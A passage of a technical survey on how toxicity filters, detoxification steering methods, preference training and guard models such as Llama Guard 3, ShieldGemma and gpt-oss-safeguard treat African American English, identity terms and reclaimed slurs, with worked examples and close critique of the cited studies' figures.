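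On RealToxicityPrompts the advantage was smaller. The 4chan model with medium steering and the C4 model with strong steering had similar toxicity scores (14 and 13) and similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). The advantage was clearer after both models had the same preference training. The C4 model then scored 30 on these prompts and the 4chan model 13, with almost no difference in loss. This is probably the more relevant finding, since commercial developers rely heavily on preference training. The benefit generally levelled off or shrank when the share of 4chan text rose above 10% to 15%.

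The experiment doesn't show that keeping toxic text is good for marginalised communities. Perspective scored all the outputs, so the results could miss calmly worded prejudice, which a model might well learn from 4chan. Li and colleagues also didn't report results for separate groups. Adding 4chan to C4 gave the model more abuse to learn from, but it didn't restore the harmless pages that filters wrongly remove, such as articles about same-sex marriage and pages in AAE. A direct test would restore those pages without the abuse, or keep everything and tag the toxic pages so that the model learns to tell them apart.

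There is also a security argument for removing unwanted text. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* points out that users have repeatedly got around refusal training and input filters, and that such safeguards have little chance of working when people can download a model and run it themselves. The project concerns undesirable knowledge, and its argument applies only partly to a hostile tone, because a user can supply one in the prompt. Still, anyone who downloaded Li and colleagues' 4chan model could switch off the steering and would then have a more toxic model than the one trained on C4 alone. Keeping toxic text therefore makes more sense for a company that controls how people use its model than for one that publishes the weights.

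### What developers disclose

Outsiders often can't tell which approach a developer has taken. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets, published up to 2024. The reports for Qwen, Gemma, Yi-Lightning and OLMo described toxicity classifiers. Falcon's described a blocklist of web addresses, and those for Gemini and Llama 3 referred to their companies' own safety policies. They found no description of harm filtering in the reports for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and several others, though these developers may still have filtered their data. All of the companies have since released newer models, so the survey is not a guide to current practice.

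Even the reports that mentioned filtering often gave little detail. The Gemma report said only that Google had used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content. OLMo's developers, by contrast, published their corpus, Dolma, along with the filtering code, and checked how their toxicity classifier treated different dialects of English.

Two developers could report the same filter at the same threshold and remove very different amounts of text. Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of C4's pages by filtering with Perspective at 0.5, whereas Welbl and colleagues report that only 0.6% of C4's pages score that high. Longpre's team used a version of C4 without its blocklist applied, but the blocklist removes only about 8% of pages, so it can't account for the whole difference. The two teams probably also scored the pages in different ways.

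Dodge and colleagues could measure what the blocklist removed from C4 only because they could build a version without it. If a developer publishes neither the filtered corpus nor the filter, outsiders can still find that the model handles AAE badly, but they can't tell how much of the problem the developer's filtering caused.

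## Steering a model away from toxic text as it writes

A developer who changes a corpus filter has to train a new model. Detoxifying an existing model takes much less computation, and developers can do it either by training the model a little further or by intervening each time it chooses a word. These methods still depend on text that people have labelled toxic or harmless, so the raters' mistakes can affect the model, as they can with filtering.

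### Four methods

The simplest method continues a model's training on harmless text alone, so that the model gradually loses its ability to write abuse. The developer can introduce bias when selecting that text. If raters marked friendly comments in AAE as toxic, those comments are left out of the extra training data, and the model loses some of its ability to write AAE too.

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) describe PPLM, a method that steers a model by changing its hidden states, the internal numbers that represent the text so far, without changing its weights. A small classifier estimates from these numbers whether the text has some property, such as toxicity. Before each new word, PPLM calculates which small changes to the hidden states would most shift the classifier's estimate in the desired direction. It makes three to ten such changes, and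 the model then picks its next word from the altered state. PPLM also keeps the new word probabilities close to the original ones so that the text stays fluent. The developer sets the strength of the steering, and at zero the model writes as it did before. If the classifier has learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity, PPLM pushes the model away from gay people as a topic.

GeDi, which Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, developed as a faster alternative, changes the word probabilities directly. It uses a second, smaller language model that can predict the next word in two ways, as if the text were harmless or as if it were toxic. Comparing the two predictions gives the probability that the text will be harmless if a particular word comes next. GeDi then reweights the main model's choices:

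new probability of *w* ∝ *P*(*w*) × *Q*(*w*)^ω

Here *P*(*w*) is the main model's probability for the word *w*, *Q*(*w*) is the probability that the text is harmless if *w* comes next, and ω sets the strength of the steering. The symbol ∝ means that GeDi rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "My brother is", and the main model gives "tall" and "gay" the same probability. In this invented example, the second model gives "tall" a probability of 0.019 in harmless text and 0.001 in toxic text, so *Q* is 0.019 ÷ 0.020, or 0.95. It gives "gay" a probability of 0.01 in both, so *Q* is 0.5. With ω = 1, "tall" becomes 1.9 times as likely as "gay". With ω = 10, it becomes about 600 times as likely (1.9^10), and the model will almost never write that the brother is gay.

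GeDi's main advantage is speed. Krause and colleagues measured 0.095 seconds per token with GeDi, compared with 3.1 with PPLM and 0.060 with the unsteered model.

In the last method, the model writes several complete drafts and a toxicity classifier scores them. The method keeps the draft with the lowest score. It has no threshold, so it can reject a draft even if its score is very low. If a relevant answer that mentions gay people scores 0.05 and a vague one that avoids the subject scores 0.03, the user gets the vague one.

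Choosing among drafts can greatly reduce toxicity by the usual measure. Welbl and colleagues let their unfiltered model write up to four drafts, stopping early if one had a toxicity score below 0.01. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.87 to 0.31 after toxic openings, and from 0.44 to 0.05 after other openings. PPLM lowered these figures only to 0.76 and 0.25.

### The effect on AAE and identity terms

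In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied all four methods to GPT-2 medium, a model with 345 million parameters. Each method needs toxicity labels, which they took from Civil Comments, a large public set of online comments. They then measured perplexity on three kinds of harmless tweets: AAE tweets, white-aligned English versions of those tweets, and 1,000 tweets containing minority identity terms.

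PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets with identity terms. The further training and GeDi also disproportionately harmed the model's handling of African American English (AAE) and identity terms.

Stronger steering widened the gap. Without GeDi, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets as on the white-aligned ones, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased ω. They set ω to 0.3 for their main comparison because GeDi's default of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite. In the example above, an ω of 30 would make "tall" more than 200 million times as likely as "gay".

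Perplexity rises steeply when a model gives even a few words almost no chance of appearing, but a reader might barely notice that those words are missing. A ratio of 400 therefore doesn't mean that the model's answers to AAE speakers are 400 times worse, so Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge the text. Each model continued the first halves of 50 AAE and 50 white-aligned tweets for 30 tokens. The crowdworkers compared a detoxified model's continuation with the original model's and chose the better one for toxicity, topic, fluency and style.

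The detoxified models wrote less toxic text, but most also wrote worse text, especially after AAE openings. The clearest difference was that every detoxified model was worse at staying on topic after AAE openings than after white-aligned ones. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuation on this measure only half as often after AAE openings.

In one pair, the writer confronts a man who is disrespecting a woman, and also mentions being a virgin. With PPLM, the model continued the white-aligned version with "in order to get him to leave me alone" and the AAE version with "in heaven and he was like, 'Oh you're from Michigan'". Only the AAE version contained a reclaimed slur, so the classifier may have reacted to that word rather than to the grammar.

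GPT-2 medium is an old, very small model with no preference training, so these figures can't be applied to current chatbots. The training data were comments and the test data were tweets, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch probably explains part of the rise in perplexity on white-aligned tweets. If AAE tweets differ even more from the comments, it may also explain part of the gap between the dialects. But the result isn't peculiar to this set-up, since the same pattern appeared in the corpus-filtering experiment, which used a model four times the size.

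### Bias that loss doesn't reveal

Xu and colleagues reported no perplexity for the method that chooses among drafts, because filtering finished text doesn't change the model's perplexity. Such a filter, if biased, could remove nearly every mention of a group without changing it.

Welbl and colleagues showed that the problem remains even if the calculation includes the filter. They considered a filter that always accepts drafts it classifies as harmless and accepts the others with a small probability ε. The model writes new drafts until one passes.

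Suppose the model writes a certain text with probability *p*, and the filter accepts it with probability *c*. The probability that this text is the final output is *p* × *c* ÷ *Z*, where *Z* is the average acceptance rate over all drafts. Since *c* is at least ε and *Z* is at most 1, this probability is at least ε × *p*. Loss per token is the negative logarithm of the text's probability divided by *n*, its number of tokens, so the filter can raise it by at most −(ln ε)/*n*.

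With ε = 0.1 and a text of 100 tokens, the limit is 2.3 ÷ 100, or 0.023. Suppose the classifier flags every text about gay people, and 2% of the model's drafts are about gay people. The filter rejects nine in ten of these drafts, so their share of the final output falls tenfold, to about 0.2%. But loss per token on such texts rises by no more than 0.023, or about 2% in perplexity, because it averages the effect of rejecting a whole text over all its tokens.

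For texts of 1,000 tokens, the filter could accept only one flagged draft in 100 million and still raise loss by less than 0.02.

The proof doesn't cover filters that pick the best of a fixed number of drafts. For the best of four, Welbl and colleagues calculated that loss would rise by at most 0.09 to 0.13, depending on the group the text was about. They warn against treating the similarity of these figures as evidence of fairness. A large difference in loss between groups can indicate bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out. Developers can check for missing topics more directly by counting how often the output mentions each group before and after filtering.

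### Newer forms of steering

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, steered models with sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into thousands of features that people can often interpret. They ran a list of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through each model, noted which features responded, and weakened those features as the model wrote. With the strongest steering, GPT-2 Small's toxicity fell almost to zero, but nearly all its output became incoherent. The larger Gemma-2-2B stayed fluent.

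Steering hardly affected either model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. But Goyal and colleagues measured toxicity, fluency and general ability, and average scores on all three could be good even if steering made the models worse at handling African American English (AAE). Features chosen with a list of slurs may also respond to reclaimed uses of those words.

Steering can also make a model more receptive to a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Even after an opening in AAE, all six assigned lower perplexity to a standard English continuation than to an AAE one. The researchers computed the average difference between the models' hidden states for AAE and standard English versions of the same tweets, then added this difference to the hidden states as the models ran.

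When the models had to choose between two continuations of an AAE opening, steering raised the share of AAE choices by 18 to 24 percentage points. Their choices after standard English openings changed by less than three points. Three AAE speakers on the research team compared continuations without knowing which came from the steered model. They judged the steered text a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the original text in 10%. They called the steered text exaggerated in 5% of cases and the original in 35%. A developer could add this difference only for users who want replies in AAE. The researchers warn that reversing it could make the bias worse.

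### Does preference training remove the bias?

Preference training might correct biases from earlier stages. Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) tested this for transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*. They compared four base models with versions trained by supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), or both. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In DPO, it learns from pairs of answers to make the one people preferred more likely than the other.

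The models continued 90,000 openings such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and". A classifier labelled each continuation's regard for the person as positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the percentage of continuations about gender-diverse people that were labelled negative, minus the same percentage for men and women.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
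|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone clearly narrowed the gap in the two Pythia models, barely changed it in Llama 7B, and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. Fine-tuning followed by DPO, the usual order, left the gap unchanged in one model and widened it in the other three.

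In one example, the opening described someone "living as an out and proud bigender person". The base Llama 13B went on to describe transitioning as slow but important. After DPO, the model wrote that the person was "living a lie" and afraid of being fired. The classifier counts such a passage as negative, although a story about discrimination at work may be sympathetic and true to life. The classifier may also be biased against some identity terms. A constant bias would inflate all the gaps in the table, but it wouldn't easily explain why they grew during training.

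Ovalle and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. One of the preference datasets includes insults and sexual material so that models can learn to refuse it. DPO trains a model on both the preferred and the rejected answer, but fine-tuning trains it only on the preferred one, which may itself contain stigmatising language. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the data.

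They also measured what DPO had rewarded, using 15,600 pairs of stigmatising sentences, such as "Transgender people are unfit for professional work" and the same claim about a binary gender group. For each pair, they checked which sentence's probability had risen more, relative to the model before DPO. Without bias, each group's sentence would rise more in half the pairs. The sentence about gender-diverse people rose more in 51% to 92% of pairs, with the highest figure from Llama 13B after both kinds of training. In the other three models, the rate was lower after both kinds than after DPO alone. Bias therefore persisted after preference training in both tests, but the tests differed on which kind of training made it worse.

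Developers could easily have missed these problems. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 15 leading preference-trained models and found that the bias benchmarks in use dealt mainly with men and women.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) also found little reduction in bias when it followed the small model OLMo 2 1B through its later training. The test used pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotypical than the other. The model favoured the more stereotypical sentence in 59.1% of pairs after supervised fine-tuning, 59.9% after DPO, and 59.4% after further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For sentences about disability, the figure rose from 69% to 72% with DPO and then fell slightly.

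### What the reward favours

Reward models may be one reason preference training doesn't correct bias against dialects. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers where the better one was known. When they used rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE), the models' accuracy fell by four percentage points on average. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN. For "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

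For AAE prompts, all 17 reward models also scored a standard English reply above an AAE reply (*d* between 0.34 and 0.85). A chatbot trained with them would learn to answer AAE speakers in standard English. But when Mire and colleagues scored AAE text written by people, without prompts, the results were mixed, with slightly more models favouring AAE than standard English. Awkward conversions may explain part of the apparent bias. That would fit Yang's finding of small differences in both directions, because AAE speakers had rewritten the problems in that test themselves.

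A reward model that handled every dialect equally well could still fail to reflect a minority's preferences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that standard preference training combines everyone's judgements into one reward, so a group's influence depends on how much of the data it supplies. In a controlled experiment, using separate rewards for groups with different preferences narrowed the gap between those groups.

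*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) measured how far models adapt to a user's style after each stage of training. The preference stage made models less likely to match informal writing in all ten of the model series tested. After this stage, OLMo-2-7B matched almost none of the AAE in tweets written by people, though supervised fine-tuning had already removed most of its tendency to match informal users. Some users won't mind, since the AAE speakers in Basoah and colleagues' video experiment preferred an assistant that used standard English, but those who want replies in AAE may find it hard to get them.

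Preference training reduces openly expressed prejudice. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version trained to be a safe assistant. When the models were asked how far they agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and negative traits, the rate of biased answers fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the trained one. But when they had to match "black" and "white" with words like "wallet" and "revolver", the rate of biased pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be chance.

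Sun and colleagues suggest that the trained model doesn't recognise race as the topic of the matching task, so its safety training has no effect there. Tests on the smaller Llama 3 8B supported this. Its hidden states represented "black" and "white" more as colours than as races. Inserting hidden states from a text about race reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%.

The same evidence raises doubts about whether the matching task measures racial prejudice at all. If the model reads "black" as a colour, it may be repeating the old association of black with evil and white with innocence. The 70B model gave almost the same answers (93.6%) when told explicitly that the words were colours. With names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake" instead, the rate fell to 38.5%, below chance.

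## Guard models: whose words are flagged while the system is in use

Preference training makes a chatbot less likely to write abuse, but it can't guarantee how the chatbot will answer a particular message. Many developers therefore add a guard model. Most current guards are language models, so in principle they can take in more context than a classifier like Perspective and should mistake fewer identity terms and reclaimed slurs for abuse. Two audits from 2026 suggest that they still make these mistakes.

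### From a written policy to a verdict

A guard model compares a text with a policy, a written description of the content to flag. Chance and Chang describe how four widely used guard models classify text.

Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels a text safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, names which of 14 hazard categories it falls under, such as violent crime, defamation or hate. The hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". A gay man who proudly uses a reclaimed slur for himself isn't demeaning anyone, so a guard that followed this definition closely would let his post through.

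Google's ShieldGemma scores a text using a prompt that contains the text, a policy and a question about whether the text violates the policy. The model calculates the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, and the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the two. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "No" has 0.30, the score is 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 0.60, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5. ShieldGemma's hate speech policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. A friendly post with a reclaimed slur fits both descriptions, and the policy has no rule for which one takes priority.

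WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives yes-or-no verdicts on whether a user's request is harmful, whether the chatbot's response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Its training data covered 13 kinds of harm, but its output doesn't include them, so a developer can't tell which one led to a wrong verdict. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation returns a separate score for each category, such as hate or harassment, and the developer chooses the thresholds.

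Specialised guards raise fewer false alarms than general-purpose models on average. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave four guards and six general-purpose models the same texts, about half of them harmful. The general-purpose models flagged 32.9% of the harmless texts on average, and all four guards flagged fewer. Two of the general-purpose models flagged a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Hu didn't break the results down by group or dialect, so a guard with a low overall false-alarm rate could still have a high one for a particular community.

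### Policies fixed by training and policies in the prompt

WildGuard learned its policy during training, so if a platform finds that it flags too many harmless posts by Black users, the platform has to retrain or replace it rather than rewrite a rule.

Other guards take their policy from the prompt each time they run. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls this "bring-your-own-policy" moderation. The developer writes the categories, definitions and thresholds, and the model reasons from them to choose a label. The same guard could let a forum for queer adults permit reclaimed slurs and a children's site ban them.

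Adding a policy to the prompt achieves little if the guard hasn't learned to use one. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares guards on DynaBench, a set of conversations with custom rules. Qwen3Guard-8B, trained by Alibaba on a fixed set of harm categories, caught 2.25% of the violations, while DynaGuard-8B, trained to apply supplied rules, caught 68.91%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen3Guard because many of the rules have nothing to do with safety; *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Never use emojis". Still, a developer who added a clause about reclaimed slurs to the prompt of a guard trained on fixed categories might see no change.

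### An audit of web sentences

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guards flag some groups more than others. It compared three guards of similar size (Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge) with four pretraining filters: C4's blocklist, the HateBase word list, the FastText toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities.

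The team took 102,727 English pages from a 2024 web crawl and used software to find sentences that mention particular groups. The software looked up named people's gender and country of birth in Wikidata, and searched for words for gender identities and nationalities. A "transgender mention" can be a sentence that names a transgender person or uses a word such as "transgender". Each guard received the sentences one at a time, as if a user had typed them to a chatbot. The table gives the percentage of each group's mentions that each system flagged.

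| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |
| C4's blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| FastText classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBase word list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

All three guards flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Qwen3Guard also flagged mentions of non-binary people more often than mentions of men (52.9%), but MD-Judge flagged them less often (23.8%) and Llama Guard about equally often (18.9%). The paper's text describes all three guards as more sensitive to non-binary mentions, but its figures support this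 only for Qwen3Guard.

### Why the rates are so high

The flagging rates, such as a fifth of sentences about men, are this high because of how the researchers chose the sentences. Stranisci and colleagues compared groups using 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. On 257,210 other sentences from the same pages, which no filter had flagged, each guard flagged only about 1.5% to 4.2%.

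The published rates don't quite match this description. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For men they add up to only 77%, so some sentences in the comparison must have passed all four filters. The set still contains a far higher share of suspect text than ordinary web pages do. C4's blocklist caught 47.3% of the mentions of men here, compared with about 2% in Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier study of such pages.

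This selection makes the gaps harder to interpret. The blocklist consists largely of sexual words, and it matched many more of the transgender mentions than the cisgender ones. The guards tend to flag sexual content, so they may have flagged more transgender mentions because more of those sentences were sexual, not because they mentioned transgender people.

The published rates allow a rough check of how much of each gap blocklist matches could explain. Suppose Llama Guard flagged only sentences that matched the blocklist, and flagged those at the same rate for both groups. Its rate for transgender mentions would then be about 34% (21.5 × 76.8 ÷ 48.5). The difference in blocklist matches alone could not push the rate higher than that, and the actual rate was 38.1%. The same calculation gives 52% for MD-Judge and 69% for Qwen3Guard, both above the actual rates, so blocklist matches could account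 for those two gaps entirely. For women, the calculated rate is two to five points below the actual rate for all three guards.

Even the unexplained part may not be bias against the group, because a sentence from a pornographic site and one from a sex education page can each contain one blocklisted term. A better test would change only the identity term in each sentence, as Dixon and colleagues did with Jigsaw's classifier.

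### The Central American figures

The most extreme result is for Central America. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of mentions of the region, compared with 26.2% for the other regions combined and 6.5% for Western Europe. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% of the Central America mentions, and MD-Judge flagged 65.9%.

Stranisci and colleagues don't report how many sentences this result is based on. They had 9,975 sentences for all 17 world regions and analysed only regions with at least 50. The HateBase list matched 0.2% of the Central American mentions. In a group of 400 or fewer, one match would round to at least 0.3%, so the group must contain more than 400 sentences. The result therefore isn't an accident of a tiny sample.

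The sentences may still come from very few sources. C4's blocklist matched 99.3% of them, which would be less surprising if most came from a few pornographic or escort sites that list women by nationality than if they came from varied writing about Guatemala, Panama and their neighbours. The FastText classifier flagged only 8.1%, so the text was probably more sexual than hostile. The researchers calculated their margins of error as if each sentence were independent, so the margins would be much too narrow if hundreds came from the same few pages. The figures are therefore weak evidence that guard models block ordinary text about Central America.

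### What people would have kept

Two people then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 91.3% of those the guard models flagged and 88.5% of those the filters flagged. One flagged sentence came from a film review that praised the character of an African-American drag queen and linked her to the activist Sylvia Rivera.

Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the filters and guards disagreed on them. Such sentences are likely to include more mistakes than a random sample would, so the 91.3% is not a false-positive rate for the guards. The annotators were two linguistics students interning with the research team. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, a score of 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

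The annotators also answered a different question from the one a guard answers. The researchers asked them whether they would remove the text and what harm could follow from keeping or removing it. Someone might want a language model to learn from a sentence but not want a chatbot to write it. For example, the annotators kept an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad", and one explained that sex workers might feel unrepresented without it. A company could reasonably block the same advertisement in a chatbot's answer.

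They most often wanted to keep a text because it contained practical information (76 sentences), a political viewpoint (54) or a representation of a social group (37). One of the practical sentences explained how doctors examine a wart. Llama Guard and MD-Judge passed it, but Qwen3Guard labelled it "controversial", a middle category. The researchers counted this category as unsafe, which raises Qwen3Guard's flagging rates throughout the audit.

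The guards' results also differed. On the same scale, agreement was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but Llama Guard's agreement was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Among the sentences that no filter had flagged, about two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, while three quarters of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and how groups are represented. Whether a user's sentence gets through can therefore depend on which guard a company uses.

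### Reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang tested guard models on text that people from the affected communities had labelled. They reused the 300 posts with three slurs from the earlier test of Perspective. They compared each guard with a related general-purpose model: Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1, ShieldGemma with Gemma 2, Omni-Moderation with GPT-4o, and WildGuard with a model they call WildChat. Perspective served as a baseline.

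The general-purpose models had to classify each slur as reclaimed or derogatory. Most of the guards can't make this distinction directly, so the researchers counted a flagged post as "derogatory" and an unflagged one as "reclaimed". This could misrepresent a guard that flagged a post for another reason, such as sexual content. That rarely happened with Llama Guard, which assigned the hate category to nearly every post it flagged, whether or not the slur was reclaimed.

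Most systems' agreement with the community's majority view was close to chance. For the n-word, the best score was Llama 3.1's 0.04, where 0 is chance. Guards did not consistently beat general-purpose models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, but Llama Guard scored about the same as Llama 3.1, and WildGuard did worst of all. Most of the newer systems did at least somewhat better than Perspective, which was near the bottom.

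WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs as a harmful request, along with nearly every derogatory use. Its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, and the test used social media posts, so the results are weak evidence of how well it does that job. But people also write to chatbots informally, and a friendly message containing the n-word from a Black user is the kind of input WildGuard is meant to check.

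Omni-Moderation often wrongly gave reclaimed uses high scores for hate or harassment, but gave many derogatory uses of the b-word hate scores close to zero.

The labels limit what the agreement scores can show. Chance and colleagues, who collected them, had six to nine people judge each slur. When the raters decided only whether a use was reclaimed, their agreement was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. If raters agree no more often than chance, their majority vote is close to arbitrary, and no system could reliably match it.

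Both the systems' scores and the raters' agreement were highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from the labels rather than the systems, which would weaken the conclusion that guards serve Black users worst. WildGuard's result doesn't have this problem, because it flagged almost everything and relabelling the posts wouldn't change that.

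### Adding a definition

An obvious remedy for a guard model that misclassifies reclaimed slurs is to explain reclamation in its prompt. Chance and Chang tried this with the systems whose prompts they could change. They left out WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, whose policies they treated as fixed.

The basic prompt asked for a label, the context of the slur, and a short reason. The expanded prompt defined a reclaimed use as one in which members of the group that took the word back use it to express pride, camaraderie or a shared identity. It defined a derogatory use as one that disparages someone, and noted that members of a group can also disparage one another. It also defined eight contexts, such as quotation, sarcasm and counter-speech.

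The expanded prompt raised the F1 scores of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 for recognising reclaimed uses of slurs, but lowered those of Llama 3.1 and WildChat. For every slur, more than half of the labels that Gemma 2 changed became correct. For Llama 3.1 and WildChat, most of the changes were for the worse.

The definitions may not account for all of the gains. Unlike the basic prompt, the expanded prompt also told the models to assume that the writer belonged to the community. The human raters had made the same assumption when they chose their labels, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the models the information that the raters had. In real use, a guard model usually has no information about who wrote a message, so it couldn't rely on that part of the prompt.

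The models' explanations changed more than their decisions. Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", became common in the explanations. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the expanded prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*. More specific observations disappeared, such as that a use of the b-word was affectionate or playful. A moderator who read the new explanations could easily think that the model had understood reclamation when it had mainly repeated the prompt.

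Definitions also had uneven effects on how accurately the models identified the context. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 40%, and Gemma 2's from 25% to 41%. WildChat's fell from 28% to 5%, well below the 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight options, because it started assigning almost everything to the same three contexts.

### A lower score for everything

ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after Chance and Chang added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The benefit appeared large, but the model's scores fell for derogatory posts (by 0.06 on average) as well as reclaimed ones (by 0.13).

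A system can improve on this test without getting better at telling the two uses apart. Most of the posts were reclaimed uses, and ShieldGemma originally flagged too many of them, so almost any change that made it more lenient would have raised its test score. A drop of 0.13 in a post's score is enough to unflag it if it had scored between 0.50 and 0.63, whatever the writer meant.

For the n-word, the average score fell by 0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones, so the added sentence barely helped ShieldGemma distinguish them. For the b-word, scores fell more for derogatory uses (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). The larger overall drop for reclaimed posts must therefore come mostly from the f-word, where the added sentence may have helped a little. A platform that adopted this change would silence fewer Black users but also let through more racist abuse of them, much as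 it could by raising the threshold.

### Newer guards and policies with exceptions

The audit tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which all date from 2024. It didn't include newer guards that reason step by step from a supplied policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. Such guards should be better at following a clause about reclaimed slurs, but tests on other subjects suggest that exceptions are still difficult for them.

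Zhang and colleagues wrote policies for 1,000 conversations on subjects such as privacy, fraud and discrimination, and asked models to list every rule each conversation broke. In the simplest version, each rule stood alone. A harder version added exceptions, which cancel a rule in some cases, and conditions that make a rule stricter. An example of a rule with an exception would be "Flag slurs, unless the writer is using one for their own group with affection".

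When the rules were simple, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b correctly listed every broken rule, and no others, for 38.6% of conversations. When the rules had exceptions and conditions, it did so for 2.0%. The general-purpose model GPT-5.5 fell from 54.0% to 35.3%. A fully correct list is a demanding standard, since the harder policies had about 29 rules and a typical conversation broke six of them. Much of the difficulty came from handling so many rules together. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time, with its relevant exceptions and conditions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got the full list right for 42.3% of conversations. A developer who wants a guard to handle reclaimed slurs may therefore do better to ask about them separately than to add a paragraph to a long policy.

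Some of the errors resemble those of older classifiers. The models matched a keyword in a rule to a keyword in the conversation without checking who was speaking, or whether the speaker endorsed or rejected a statement. With slurs, this would get someone flagged for quoting abuse they had received. The models also applied exceptions too readily when a single phrase seemed to fit, which would let an abuser through for adding a friendly emoji to a slur.

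OpenAI is fairly open about the limits of these guards in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In an internal test that required applying several policies to a text and getting all of them right, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b succeeded 46.3% of the time, slightly more often than the much larger GPT-5 (43.2%). A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, as OpenAI acknowledges, but developers lack good labels for reclaimed slurs.

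Reasoning from a policy is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI's moderation uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that a similar reasoning model checks. This could help users whose harmless posts are wrongly flagged by the small classifier, because the reasoning model can clear them, but abuse that the classifier misses never reaches the reasoning model.

OpenAI's only fairness test of gpt-oss-safeguard uses BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes in its answers. The larger version of the model answered 93% of the ambiguous questions correctly. BBQ doesn't test whose writing a guard flags, so a guard could do equally well on it and still flag harmless posts in African American English (AAE) more often than other harmless posts.

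### Checking the question or the answer

Whose words a guard flags also depends on where the developer puts it. A guard on the input checks what the user writes, while a guard on the output checks what the chatbot writes.

Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) compared these options at Microsoft in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*. They used 1,250 conversations with prompts that annotators had written about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, many of them deliberately harmful. They counted how often the user received a relevant, harmless answer and how often a harmful answer got through.

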